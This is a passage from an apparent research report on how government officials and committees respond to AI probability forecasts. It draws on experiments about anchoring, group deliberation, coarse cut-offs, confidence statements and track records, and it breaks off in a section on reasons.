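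Scores can also protect officials from blame. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that allowed longer sentences for those at high risk, yet average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have given judges political cover for leniency, because a judge could point to the score if the offender committed another crime. Arni and Körtner describe the reverse pressure. If an AI advisor warns that a ceasefire may fail, an official who evacuates her staff can cite the warning even if the ceasefire holds, but staying would be harder to defend if it fails.

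### Why a good forecast may go unused

Officials often don't see good forecasts. From 2010 to 2020, the US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. Staff traded points on questions about world events, and the price of each outcome gave its estimated probability. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one insider estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports before its funding ran out.

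*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) examines why, using interviews with 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or the tournament that produced the superforecasters. The table shows the share of interviewees who gave each explanation.

| Explanation | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
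| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Part of the bureaucratic problem was that no office had a duty to put the market's forecasts into reports. The market also gave junior and senior analysts equal weight, which threatened people who had built careers on their expertise. Some interviewees thought managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes.

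One interviewee explained the lack of interest in forecasts by arguing that most high-stakes decisions do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That may be true of a decision to support an ally, but a doubled risk should matter to anyone deciding whether to evacuate an embassy. Others thought the forecasts seemed too technical, or said that officials struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) gives a British example. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the forecaster Michael Story, the government adviser Dominic Cummings said that some of the most useful material he received explained how things worked and what the options were, rather than forecasting what would happen.

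The percentages from the interviews are rough. Samotin and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own contacts and asked mainly how to turn new forecasting tools into permanent programs. They counted an answer as support for an explanation if even one of the three researchers thought it fit. The tools' difficulty may seem unimportant only because so few people tried them. In Fribourg, where using the algorithm was part of the job, many caseworkers at first refused to fill in the long questionnaire it required, until supervisors made it almost compulsory.

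An AI advisor avoids some of these obstacles because it can explain its forecast, and an official can consult it without waiting for an agency to adopt it. But it does not give analysts a reason to cite a forecast that contradicts their own. Sixty percent of the interviewees wanted to require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement, while some others feared that people would treat this as a formality.

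### Which numbers officials notice

Officials do respond to some numbers. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos asked 1,713 local government employees in the United States to compare made-up evaluations of social programs (*What policymakers want*, 2026). Each person saw tables describing two programs and chose which to recommend, if either. The tables gave details such as the size of the effect, the cost, the evaluation method and the political support, which the researchers varied at random.

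| Change in the description | Effect on the chance of a recommendation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 |
| Favorable politics instead of unfavorable | +8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | +5.7 |
| Statistically significant result instead of insignificant | +4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomized experiment instead of focus groups | +2.2 (not statistically significant) |

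The size of a program's effect influenced participants far more than the quality of the evidence for it. They even judged the same research design to be more reliable when the effect was large. If officials read AI forecasts this way, a striking figure such as a 90% chance of collapse might make its sources seem more reliable than they are.

Participants were also over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend programs with large effects when the tables showed them as percentage changes instead of in percentage points or standard deviations. In one scenario, a program cut a city's eviction rate from 6% to 4.5%, which is a fall of 25%, 1.5 percentage points or half a standard deviation.

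These findings seem to conflict with Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment at the National War College, where officials responded to the soundness of an estimate. But those officials read plain statements about analytic confidence, while Spohn and colleagues' participants had to infer reliability from details like sample size, which were mixed in with many other facts. The two groups also had very different jobs. Only 0.7% of the local employees contacted for Spohn and colleagues' study took part, and few participants were elected officials. The numbers in that study were estimates of programs' effects, not probabilities of events.

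### AI in government offices

Many policymakers now use AI, though probably more for research and writing than for forecasts. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Hawkins, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). Among Republicans, 69% used AI daily, compared with 57% of Democrats. The figures do not measure how many receive probability forecasts or change a decision because of one, and respondents may not know how much AI has influenced them.

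AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes how hard it is to find out how officials use chatbots. The group, which campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms, studied Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. A British request did produce some of the technology secretary's prompts, including a question about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI.

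After the Trump administration announced tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out that a simple formula based on trade deficits would produce many of the rates. They also found that several chatbots suggested the same formula when asked how to fix such deficits. AlgorithmWatch infers that the administration apparently took the formula from a chatbot, but calls the example "admittedly unprovable".

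The match is weak evidence that a chatbot supplied the formula, because an aide could have devised something so simple without one. Chatbots also learn from human writing, so a chatbot and an aide could have drawn on the same idea. The observers made the comparison after the announcement, when they already knew which answer they were looking for. Prompts, drafts or testimony from someone involved would be much better evidence. Even if a chatbot did supply the formula, the case is an example of officials adopting a chatbot's policy advice and is not evidence of how they respond to a probability.

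### From repeated cases to a single decision

The caseworkers and judges made the same kind of decision many times. Each Fribourg caseworker had an average of 37 job seekers in the study, and Virginia's judges had years to decide whether the scores were useful. An official who works on ceasefires may face only a few comparable ones in her career, so she will learn little from her own experience about whether to trust an AI advisor. She would need its record on many questions, including ones that other people asked.

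Caseworkers in employment offices also get better feedback than judges do. They usually learn within months whether someone has found a job. Judges can see when a defendant they released commits a crime, but not whether one they jailed would have committed one. The official has the same problem. If she sends mediators after a 37% forecast and the ceasefire holds, she cannot tell whether they saved it or whether it would have held anyway.

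A risk score such as the Public Safety Assessment gives the same ratings whenever the facts about a defendant are the same, but an AI advisor's answer can change with the wording of the question. In one of AlgorithmWatch's small tests, a chatbot reversed its answer about which policy the evidence supported when the prompt named a politician from a different party as the reader, though similar changes often made no difference. An official who dislikes a forecast can rephrase her question until she gets a number she prefers, which would make selective adherence easier than with a fixed score.

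A policymaker deciding on a ceasefire may have more help than judges in Utah had when they made the first decision about bail. The judges decided without a hearing, using a file that included only a paragraph or two about the arrest. A ceasefire decision may take weeks, with analysts, diplomats and military officers all able to challenge the forecast.

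## What an AI forecast does to group deliberation

Most research on advice tests one person at a time, but governments make many decisions in committees. When several officials receive the same forecast, it changes how much they agree as well as what each believes.

### Five officials and one forecast

Suppose five officials are due to discuss the ceasefire, and their estimates of the chance that it will collapse range from 40% to 80%. Each then reads the AI advisor's forecast of 37% and gives it a weight of 0.43.

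| Official | Before the forecast | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 39% |
| B | 50% | 44% |
| C | 60% | 50% |
| D | 70% | 56% |
| E | 80% | 62% |
| Average | 60% | 50% |
| Highest minus lowest | 40 points | 23 points |

The later figures are closer together because all five people moved towards the AI's forecast, though they learned nothing from each other. A minister who hears only these figures may think that five experienced people have roughly confirmed one another's judgment, and would then be counting one source five times.

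A shared forecast narrows the range of opinion even if the evidence is as thin as before. Because a narrow range is normally a good reason to trust an estimate more, the forecast can give the minister false confidence even if none of the five officials is overconfident.

Sensible individual decisions can also give the forecast too much influence on the group. Suppose the AI advisor is exactly as accurate as each of the five officials, and all six make independent errors. The best estimate is then the plain average of their original numbers, 56%, which gives each source a sixth of the weight. The officials' revised average is 50%, and it gives the AI advisor 43% of the weight and each official 11%.

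The next table shows how this affects accuracy, measured by the expected squared error in estimating the true chance of collapse. Each value is a multiple of one official's error without the forecast.

| | One official | Average of five, independent errors | Average of five, half of the error shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Everyone gives the forecast a weight of 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

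If the errors are independent, the forecast halves each official's expected squared error but makes the average of their five estimates slightly less accurate. Averaging already cancels much of the officials' own error, but it can't cancel the AI advisor's error because all five officials have adopted part of it. The forecast would improve the average only if the AI advisor's expected squared error were less than about 73% of an official's.

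In practice, officials share many of their errors. They read the same cables, and Friedman found that nearly all the national security officials he surveyed were overconfident. The last column shows the case where half of each official's squared error is common to all five, and there the forecast helps considerably. A shared forecast is therefore more useful to a committee whose members already think alike than to one whose members know different things.

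The officials might instead each ask the AI advisor separately. Because runs of the same program vary, they could get 30, 34, 37, 40 and 45%, which would look like five opinions. Averaging these would remove some of the chance variation, but not an error common to every run, such as one caused by a misleading news report that every search finds.

Strueder and Windschitl note that in past research, people who combined several forecasts often did not account for whether the advisors were independent.

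### Repeating a number and repeating a word

A forecast may do less harm when people repeat it as a number rather than a word. In *Combining Probability Forecasts*, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022) ran eight studies with 7,334 participants who received forecasts from more than one advisor. Participants typically averaged numerical forecasts but more often treated each verbal forecast as additional evidence, so that "likely" from two advisors became "very likely".

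In examples from *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022), when two advisors each gave a stock a 60 to 69% chance of rising, most people settled on 60 to 69%. When both advisors called a rise "rather likely", many people concluded that it was "quite likely" or even "very likely". Similarly, people stayed at 30 to 39% when both advisors gave that range, but moved towards "quite unlikely" when both said "rather unlikely".

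Either response can be correct, depending on how much the advisors' evidence overlaps, but the participants do not seem to have considered this. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* reports that they probably did not believe a second verbal forecast gave them more new information, and that the researchers found no strong evidence for any single explanation.

If three officials at a meeting all repeat the AI advisor's forecast as "37%", a listener will probably stay near 37%. If they each say "unlikely" instead, the listener may count the same source three times and come to think that a collapse is very unlikely, which means 5 to 20% on the American scale.

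The protection makes a committee underreact when its sources are independent. Suppose 30% of ceasefires collapse, and three officials with separate evidence each estimate a 60% chance that this one will. Together, their evidence implies a probability of about 95%, but a committee that averages their estimates will stay at 60%.

Mislavsky and Gaertig studied individuals who combined other people's forecasts, not groups in discussion. Because the numerical forecasts in these examples were ranges ten points wide, the examples do not show whether people would treat an exact 37% differently from 30 to 39%.

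### Conflicting estimates of bin Laden's location

A leader can also face conflicting probabilities, as President Obama did before the 2011 raid in Abbottabad. Officials put the chance that bin Laden was there at anywhere from 30 or 40% to 95%. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, told Obama that the analysts had the same intelligence but different experiences. Some had recently succeeded against al-Qaeda, while Morell had lived through the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. Obama found the discussion confusing and at one point called the odds fifty-fifty.

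Friedman and Zeckhauser analyzed the episode in a 2015 article, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. They argue that a decision-maker can always condense a range of probabilities into a single number. If Obama had trusted estimates of 40%, 60% and 95% equally, for example, that number would have been 65%. The analysts' disagreement was a sign that the evidence was hard to interpret, but it was no reason to move the estimate to 50%.

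Suppose an AI advisor had given everyone in the room a forecast of 60%, and each person had given it a weight of 0.43. The estimate of 40% would have risen to 49%, and the estimate of 95% would have fallen to 80%. Obama would have heard a range of 31 points instead of 55, even though the intelligence was the same. He might have found the discussion less confusing, but he would also have learned less about how much the answer depended on who was interpreting the evidence.

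### Facts that only one person knows

A committee can do better than its members would alone if they pool what they know. Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to test whether groups do this. The researchers divide the facts among the members so that each person's share favors the wrong option, while the full set favors the right one.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave such a task to 281 groups of five people recruited online. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The table shows the number of good facts minus the number of bad ones for each city.

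| | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| The facts that any one member had | 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

Only 31% of the groups that worked without help chose Eldoron, the best city, partly because people did not mention everything they knew. Groups tend to discuss facts everyone knows more than facts only one person knows, and people tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer.

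The groups also made poor use of the facts that came up. If the unassisted groups had added up the good and bad points mentioned in discussion, 60% of them would have chosen Eldoron. Across all the groups, facts about Myloria, the early favorite, were much more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about Eldoron.

Groups tend to talk most about information that every member has, such as a forecast all the officials have read. An official who alone knows that the rebels have split may listen to her colleagues debate the 37% and never mention the split. If the forecast has led everyone to expect the ceasefire to hold, her colleagues may also give her news less weight when she does mention it. This is an inference from the city experiment, in which nobody received a forecast.

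A government also can't rely on discussion to correct its officials' individual biases. Joshua Kertzer and colleagues tested this in three large experiments, reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), on three biases that can make people more hawkish: taking risks to avoid a loss, assuming that an adversary's harmful acts are deliberate, and dismissing an offer because an adversary made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a hierarchy, and diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones. The experiments didn't test anchoring, so they only suggest that it would also persist after discussion.

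### Groups that receive an AI's prediction

The most direct evidence on how groups use an AI's predictions comes from criminal justice. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 93 individuals and 92 groups of two or three people to judge whether defendants would reoffend within two years. All participants saw a short profile of each defendant and a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several American states have used. The groups discussed each case in a chat room and had to reach a consensus.

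Groups followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. As a result, groups and individuals were about equally accurate (58% and 55%, not a statistically significant difference).

| Cases | Individuals who followed the algorithm | Groups that followed it | Rate expected from voting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 73% | 74% |
| Algorithm right | 63% | 76% | 77% |
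| Algorithm wrong | 53% | 68% | 65% |

The last column is a rough calculation of what would happen if group members trusted the algorithm as much as individuals did. It assumes that the 49 groups of three decided by majority vote, and that the 43 pairs followed the algorithm whenever their two members disagreed. The calculation closely matches the actual results. The groups may have relied on the algorithm more because they needed a way to settle disagreements, even if discussion did not make anyone trust it more.

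In the chat logs, at least some groups used the algorithm's prediction to settle disagreements. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Other groups began by discussing the prediction, which a bot had posted as the first message. Chiang and colleagues suggest that this may have anchored them, but individuals also saw the prediction before deciding, so the experiment cannot establish whether discussion strengthened or weakened anchoring.

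One advantage of groups was that, unlike individuals, they were not less confident when they overruled the algorithm. When people correctly rejected a wrong prediction, group members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 and individuals at 3.81. The researchers suspect that groups rejected the algorithm when one member felt sure it was wrong, and accepted it when everyone had weak and conflicting views.

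A probability would be harder to use as a tiebreaker than a yes or no. If two officials want to evacuate the embassy and two want to stay, a 37% chance of collapse does not settle the argument, because they still have to agree on how much risk is too much. But a committee could easily turn 37% into "the AI predicts no collapse" and use that to end the discussion.

The same team later tested whether a second AI could make groups more critical of the first. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 120 groups judged defendants with help from a new algorithm, which the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. This time, participants made their own predictions before they saw the algorithm's. In most groups, a language model then acted as devil's advocate, challenging either the algorithm or the group's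 majority view. It either posted three criticisms at the start of the discussion or replied throughout.

Only the version that challenged the algorithm throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). With four versions tested, one result this strong could easily arise by chance. None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed the algorithm when it was wrong.

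The participants who argued with this version had the highest accuracy but rated their own performance lowest. They also found their teammates' contributions less useful than participants without a devil's advocate did (3.82 versus 4.41 out of 5). If the gain in accuracy is real, a committee that rates AI tools by how well meetings seem to go might reject the tool that most improves its accuracy.

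Everyone in these experiments saw the algorithm's prediction. At a real meeting, one member may have asked an AI advisor privately and can decide whether to mention its forecast. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists such selective sharing among four ways AI can enter a group's conversation. If officials mention a forecast only when it supports them, the committee will hear only forecasts that agree with whoever is speaking.

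No experiment appears to have tested whether a group discusses an AI forecast of "37%" differently from one of "30 to 45%", or whether an exact figure makes members less likely to share what only they know. Both recidivism experiments gave lay people yes-or-no predictions, so they are evidence of how lay groups use those predictions rather than probabilities.

### AI that supplies facts or moderates

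An AI can also take part in a meeting without making a forecast. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026), groups of four or five baseball fans discussed 34 upcoming games in a chat room, spending four and a half minutes on each. In half the discussions, an AI agent looked for gaps in the group's knowledge, searched the web and posted relevant facts. The researchers designed it to supply evidence and reasons without giving an opinion.

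With the agent's help, groups picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% without it (p = 0.050). Their average error, which also took the margin of victory into account, fell by 25%. In one discussion, a group doubted the San Francisco Giants' pitching, and the agent pointed out that the team's pitcher had done well in recent games. The group still favored the Boston Red Sox, but by only one or two runs, and Boston won by two.

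The agent did not improve predictions of the total number of runs, and the evidence for the gain was weaker when the authors analyzed both kinds of question together (p = 0.073). Most of them work for Unanimous AI, whose technology they were testing. The agent could also search the whole web, so it may sometimes have passed on other people's predictions. Even so, this is the closest test so far of AI in a group making a forecast, and it suggests that a committee could benefit from an AI's research without seeing its numerical forecast.

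Two experiments tested AI as a moderator that knew none of the facts. In Alsobay and colleagues' study of the three cities, some groups had a GPT-4o moderator that posted every 90 seconds, kept track of the arguments and called on people who had said little. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help. But 23% of the moderated groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of those without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

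*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from 138 groups of three, which chose among candidates for a university job. A GPT-5 moderator stepped in only when it judged that this would help. It summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members or argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. With the moderator, 56.5% of groups reached the right decision, compared with 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether the moderator wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

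Some of this gain may come from more agreement rather than better judgment. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a moderator were much more likely to vote unanimously. The moderator may sometimes have helped two members who were already right persuade the third.

The task was also easier in that each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, which gave the members a reason to compare notes. In the city experiment, by contrast, everyone began by favoring the same wrong option. A committee that has already read a shared forecast may be more like the city groups. If so, a moderator would help more before the officials see the 37% than after.

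### Rank and disagreement

Unlike officials, who have bosses, the members of these groups were strangers of equal status. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), 48 Koreans formed 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group made two business decisions, such as whom to promote. For each decision, the instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer stability and the junior to prefer ambition. In one discussion, an AI posted a counterargument about every eight messages.

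With the AI, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 out of 7, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Participants' sense that they could speak up safely did not change significantly. Juniors rated it 3.67 without the AI and 4.08 with it, far below the seniors' 5.94 and 6.17. The study had only 12 juniors, so it could have missed a real improvement in their ratings. The decisions had no right answer, so the study could not show whether the AI improved them.

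An AI forecast could make a junior official more or less willing to disagree with a minister. She may find it easier if she can cite the AI advisor's 37%, but harder if the minister cites it first, because she would then have to contradict both the minister and a system with a strong record. The experiment tested neither situation, because its AI argued against the prevailing view and gave no forecast.

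Another approach is to prepare people before they meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video.

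The researchers scored each discussion on a standard index, which gives higher scores when participants justify their views, respect counterarguments and look for common ground. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had written answers. The chatbot made a detectable difference only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

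The language model Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may be biased toward the style of argument the chatbot encouraged. The researchers reduced this concern by checking the scores against those of another model and a sample of human ratings. The index also measures how people argue, not whether they are right, so the trial cannot show that such preparation would help a committee forecast a ceasefire more accurately.

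The participants' opinions also moved closer together during the discussions. On a seven-point scale, the gap between a group's two most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points in the groups that had used the chatbot and by 0.37 in those that had watched the video. The participants had no forecast to converge on, so they presumably moved because of one another's arguments. A minister who sees only that her officials' estimates have converged cannot tell whether they persuaded one another or relied on the same AI forecast.

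## Ways of presenting an AI forecast to decision-makers

An agency can choose how to present an AI forecast to its officials, though it has little control over how confident they are or how its committees argue. If an AI advisor gives a ceasefire a 37% chance of collapse, the agency could show the exact number, a range, a description in words, or only a warning when the risk passes a certain level. It could also add the advisor's track record, its reasons for the forecast, or a statement about the evidence.

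A format should help officials follow good forecasts and resist bad ones, so making them trust forecasts more, or less, is not in itself an improvement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separately measure how often people accept the AI's answer when it is right and how often they replace it with the correct answer when it is wrong. A format that makes people accept more of both right and wrong answers could help or harm, depending on how often the AI is wrong.

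These measures don't fit probability forecasts exactly, because a forecast of 37% is not simply right or wrong. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with a right answer.

### Loan specialists and three cut-offs

The best evidence for showing people something less precise than the exact number comes from lending. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited about 150 American loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. Participants approved or denied real applications to the lender Home Credit after seeing details such as the applicant's income, time in the current job and credit scores. The researchers knew which borrowers had later repaid on time, and paid participants 10 cents for each correct decision.

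After a practice round, each specialist made ten decisions in each of five formats, in random order. One format showed no AI score, one showed the AI's exact probability of repayment, and three showed only whether that probability was above or below a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI score | 67.8% |
| Exact probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
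| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Decisions were 4 percentage points more accurate with the 50% cut-off than with the exact probability, and 6 points more accurate than with no AI. They were also about 7% faster than with the exact probability. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the applications, the accuracy advantage over the exact probability fell to 2.9 points but remained statistically significant. The exact probability was not significantly better than no AI, and the other two cut-offs gave about the same accuracy as no AI.

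All five groups of decisions were much less accurate than the AI alone. Always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 66% for approving every loan.

### How less information can lead to better decisions

A cut-off helps people who give the AI's probability the wrong weight, but not someone who already uses the probability perfectly, because she can see for herself that 63% is above 50%. In this task the AI had every detail that the specialists saw and had learned from a large set of past loans, so their own impressions added nothing to its probability. They should have approved a loan whenever that probability was above 50%, but they gave their own impressions too much weight.

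Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying, and the AI's probability is 55%. She gives the AI's probability a weight of 0.4, moves to 46% and denies the loan. If she instead learns only that the AI's probability is above 50%, and that such probabilities average 80%, she moves to 56% with the same weight and approves the loan. The less precise message makes a weak case for approval more persuasive by grouping it with much stronger ones.

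| Her own estimate | AI's probability | After seeing the exact probability | After seeing "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 46%, denies | 56%, approves |
| 40% | 95% | 62%, approves | 56%, approves |
| 25% | 95% | 53%, approves | 47%, denies |

Approval is the better choice in all three cases. The message corrects her decision in the top row, makes no difference in the middle one, and causes a mistake in the bottom one. Denying an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying lowers her chance of being right by 90 percentage points, whereas denying one with a 55% chance lowers it by only 10. The cut-off therefore improves her record only if cases like the top row are more than nine times as common as cases like the bottom row.

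In the experiment, the 50% cut-off helped on balance, mainly by leading specialists to approve good applicants they would otherwise have turned down, especially when their own estimates were between 34 and 66%. A 30% cut-off works less well because "above 30%" also covers applicants who will probably not repay.

### Why officials may still need the number

Rounding makes forecasts less accurate, but people may make better use of the information that remains. Whether they benefit overall depends on the task, and the loan task suited a cut-off unusually well.

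The equal bonuses for correct approvals and correct denials put the best threshold at 50% for everyone. Policymakers can reasonably have different thresholds. In a simple model, an official should evacuate her staff when the chance of collapse is higher than

threshold = cost of evacuating / harm that evacuating would prevent if the ceasefire collapsed

Suppose an official deciding whether to evacuate rates the harm of evacuating at 2 and the harm of staying, if the forecast event happens, at 10 on the same scale. Her threshold is 20%, so she should evacuate at 37%. A colleague who worries more about damaging the peace process rates the harm of evacuating at 5, which makes his threshold 50%, so he should not. If both see only "below 50%", he can still decide, but she can't tell whether the risk is 5% or 45%, so whoever chose the cut-off has made part of her decision for her.

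Even among the loan specialists, many picked a cut-off above 50% when Dreyfuss and Hoong asked them to choose their own, although 50% would have earned them the most.

The specialists also had no information beyond the AI's score, whereas an official may have spoken to the commanders. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested a coarse format in a task where people could find information the AI lacked. Participants recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. Participants saw either the AI's exact probability that the statement was true, that probability rounded to 24%, 57% or 81%, or only the overall share of true statements.

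| What participants saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| AI's probability, rounded to one of three values | 72.5% |
| AI's exact probability | 72.3% |

Rounded and exact probabilities worked equally well (p = 0.72). Participants clearly had or found information the AI lacked. In an earlier stage of the research, they were right 62% of the time about statements the AI gave a 50% chance of being true.

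The two experiments differ in many other ways, including the participants' experience and the number of categories, so they don't prove that private knowledge explains the different results. But theory supports that explanation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the best form of assistance depends on how capable the AI is, how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's, and how badly they misjudge the overlap.

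The number of decisions matters too. A gain of 4 percentage points means one more correct decision in every 25, which is valuable to a bank that makes many decisions but matters little to an official deciding about one ceasefire. A cut-off would make more sense for a ministry that monitors 40 ceasefires and has already agreed to review its staff's safety whenever the risk passes 20%. Even then, officials should be able to see the probability that triggered the alert.

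### Ranges and phrases

There is little evidence on whether a range such as "30 to 45%" helps people tell good forecasts from bad ones. The fact-checking experiment suggests that a less precise forecast can be harmless, but its participants saw a single rounded number rather than a range. One reason for caution about ranges is that Gaertig and Simmons found people were slightly more likely to follow a forecast that came with one, whether the forecast was good or bad.

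A range also needs a label, because "30 to 45%" could be the spread of repeated runs, disagreement between several forecasters, or a sign that the writer didn't want to be exact. If the official knows which it is, the range can help her decide whether to investigate further. With an evacuation threshold of 20%, she would evacuate at either end of the range, but with a threshold of 40%, she might first try to find out why the estimates differ. She also needs a central figure, because otherwise she and a colleague could each pick the end that suits them.

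Budescu's international study found that readers understand a phrase such as "unlikely" better when a number is printed beside it. Adding such a phrase to a number is less clearly helpful, because calling a 37% risk "unlikely" makes it sound smaller than it is. If the official wants words, "slightly more than one in three" is safer.

### Statements of confidence

Officials at the National War College took account of plain statements about what an estimate was based on. Recent studies of chatbot users show how such statements can fail.

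Readers may not know what a confidence figure refers to. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans about labels such as "85% confidence" on a chatbot's answer. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. In a later experiment with 5,151 people, indicators of confidence and sources had small effects on how people judged an answer, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

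Officials already tend to confuse likelihood with confidence, and a forecast of "37%, with 80% confidence" gives them two percentages to mix up. Confidence in the evidence is better stated in words, with a reason, as in "low confidence, because there are no reports from monitors".

Readers also struggle to infer a model's confidence from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75 to 78% of the time. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations were higher for the right one only 59 to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people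 more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

People were better calibrated and better at spotting right answers when the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") matched the model's internal probability. But their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, probably because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. An official is better placed because she can ask an analyst or wait for more intelligence. The models were also old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), so the gap may be larger or smaller now.

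An AI's expression of doubt helps only if it appears when the AI is likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which an AI placed puzzle pieces by following a person's instructions. Most participants couldn't see the board and had to judge from the AI's message whether it had chosen the right piece. They accepted 78% of the wrong placements when the AI used its ordinary messages.

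The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to every message, and an expression of doubt to messages about placements they knew were wrong. Participants now accepted only 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. In real use, however, the wrong moves aren't known in advance. The researchers therefore also tried placing the doubts according to the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors. People deferred to these doubts but did not make better decisions.

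A standard warning such as "AI forecasts may be inaccurate" would not help policymakers tell good forecasts from bad, because it appears on all of them. A confidence statement is more useful if it is based on something that varies with forecast quality, such as the number of independent sources or how much the results differ between repeated runs.

### Track records

There is promising evidence for showing decision-makers an AI's track record. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), 225 people detected fake reviews or classified satellite images and birds with an AI's help. Some participants read descriptions of how the AI performed on particular kinds of cases. These descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them catch the AI's failures and by increasing their reliance on it where it was more accurate.

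This fits the behavior of the West Point cadets, who paid attention to whether their advisor had been extensively tested. Poelitz and colleagues also cite research in which the accuracy people observed affected whether they accepted an AI's answers more than its stated confidence did. None of this work used probability forecasts, but an official should find a record of the AI's accuracy on each type of question easy to apply, because she knows whether she is asking about a ceasefire or an election.

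It is difficult to find enough similar past cases to check an AI forecast against. Suppose an AI advisor gave 140 past events probabilities of 30 to 45%, and 52 of them (37%) happened. The 95% confidence interval is about 29 to 45%, so the record supports the forecast reasonably well. But if only 12 of those events were ceasefire collapses and 5 of them happened, the interval runs from about 19 to 68%. The ceasefire record is more relevant than the general one but less reliable, and it is almost too small to use. A briefing could give both records with their counts so that the official can see how limited the ceasefire evidence is.

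### Reasons

Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that reasons help most when readers can check them. Eighty people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that the advice was right 60% of the time. Each participant saw the AI's answer in one of four formats.

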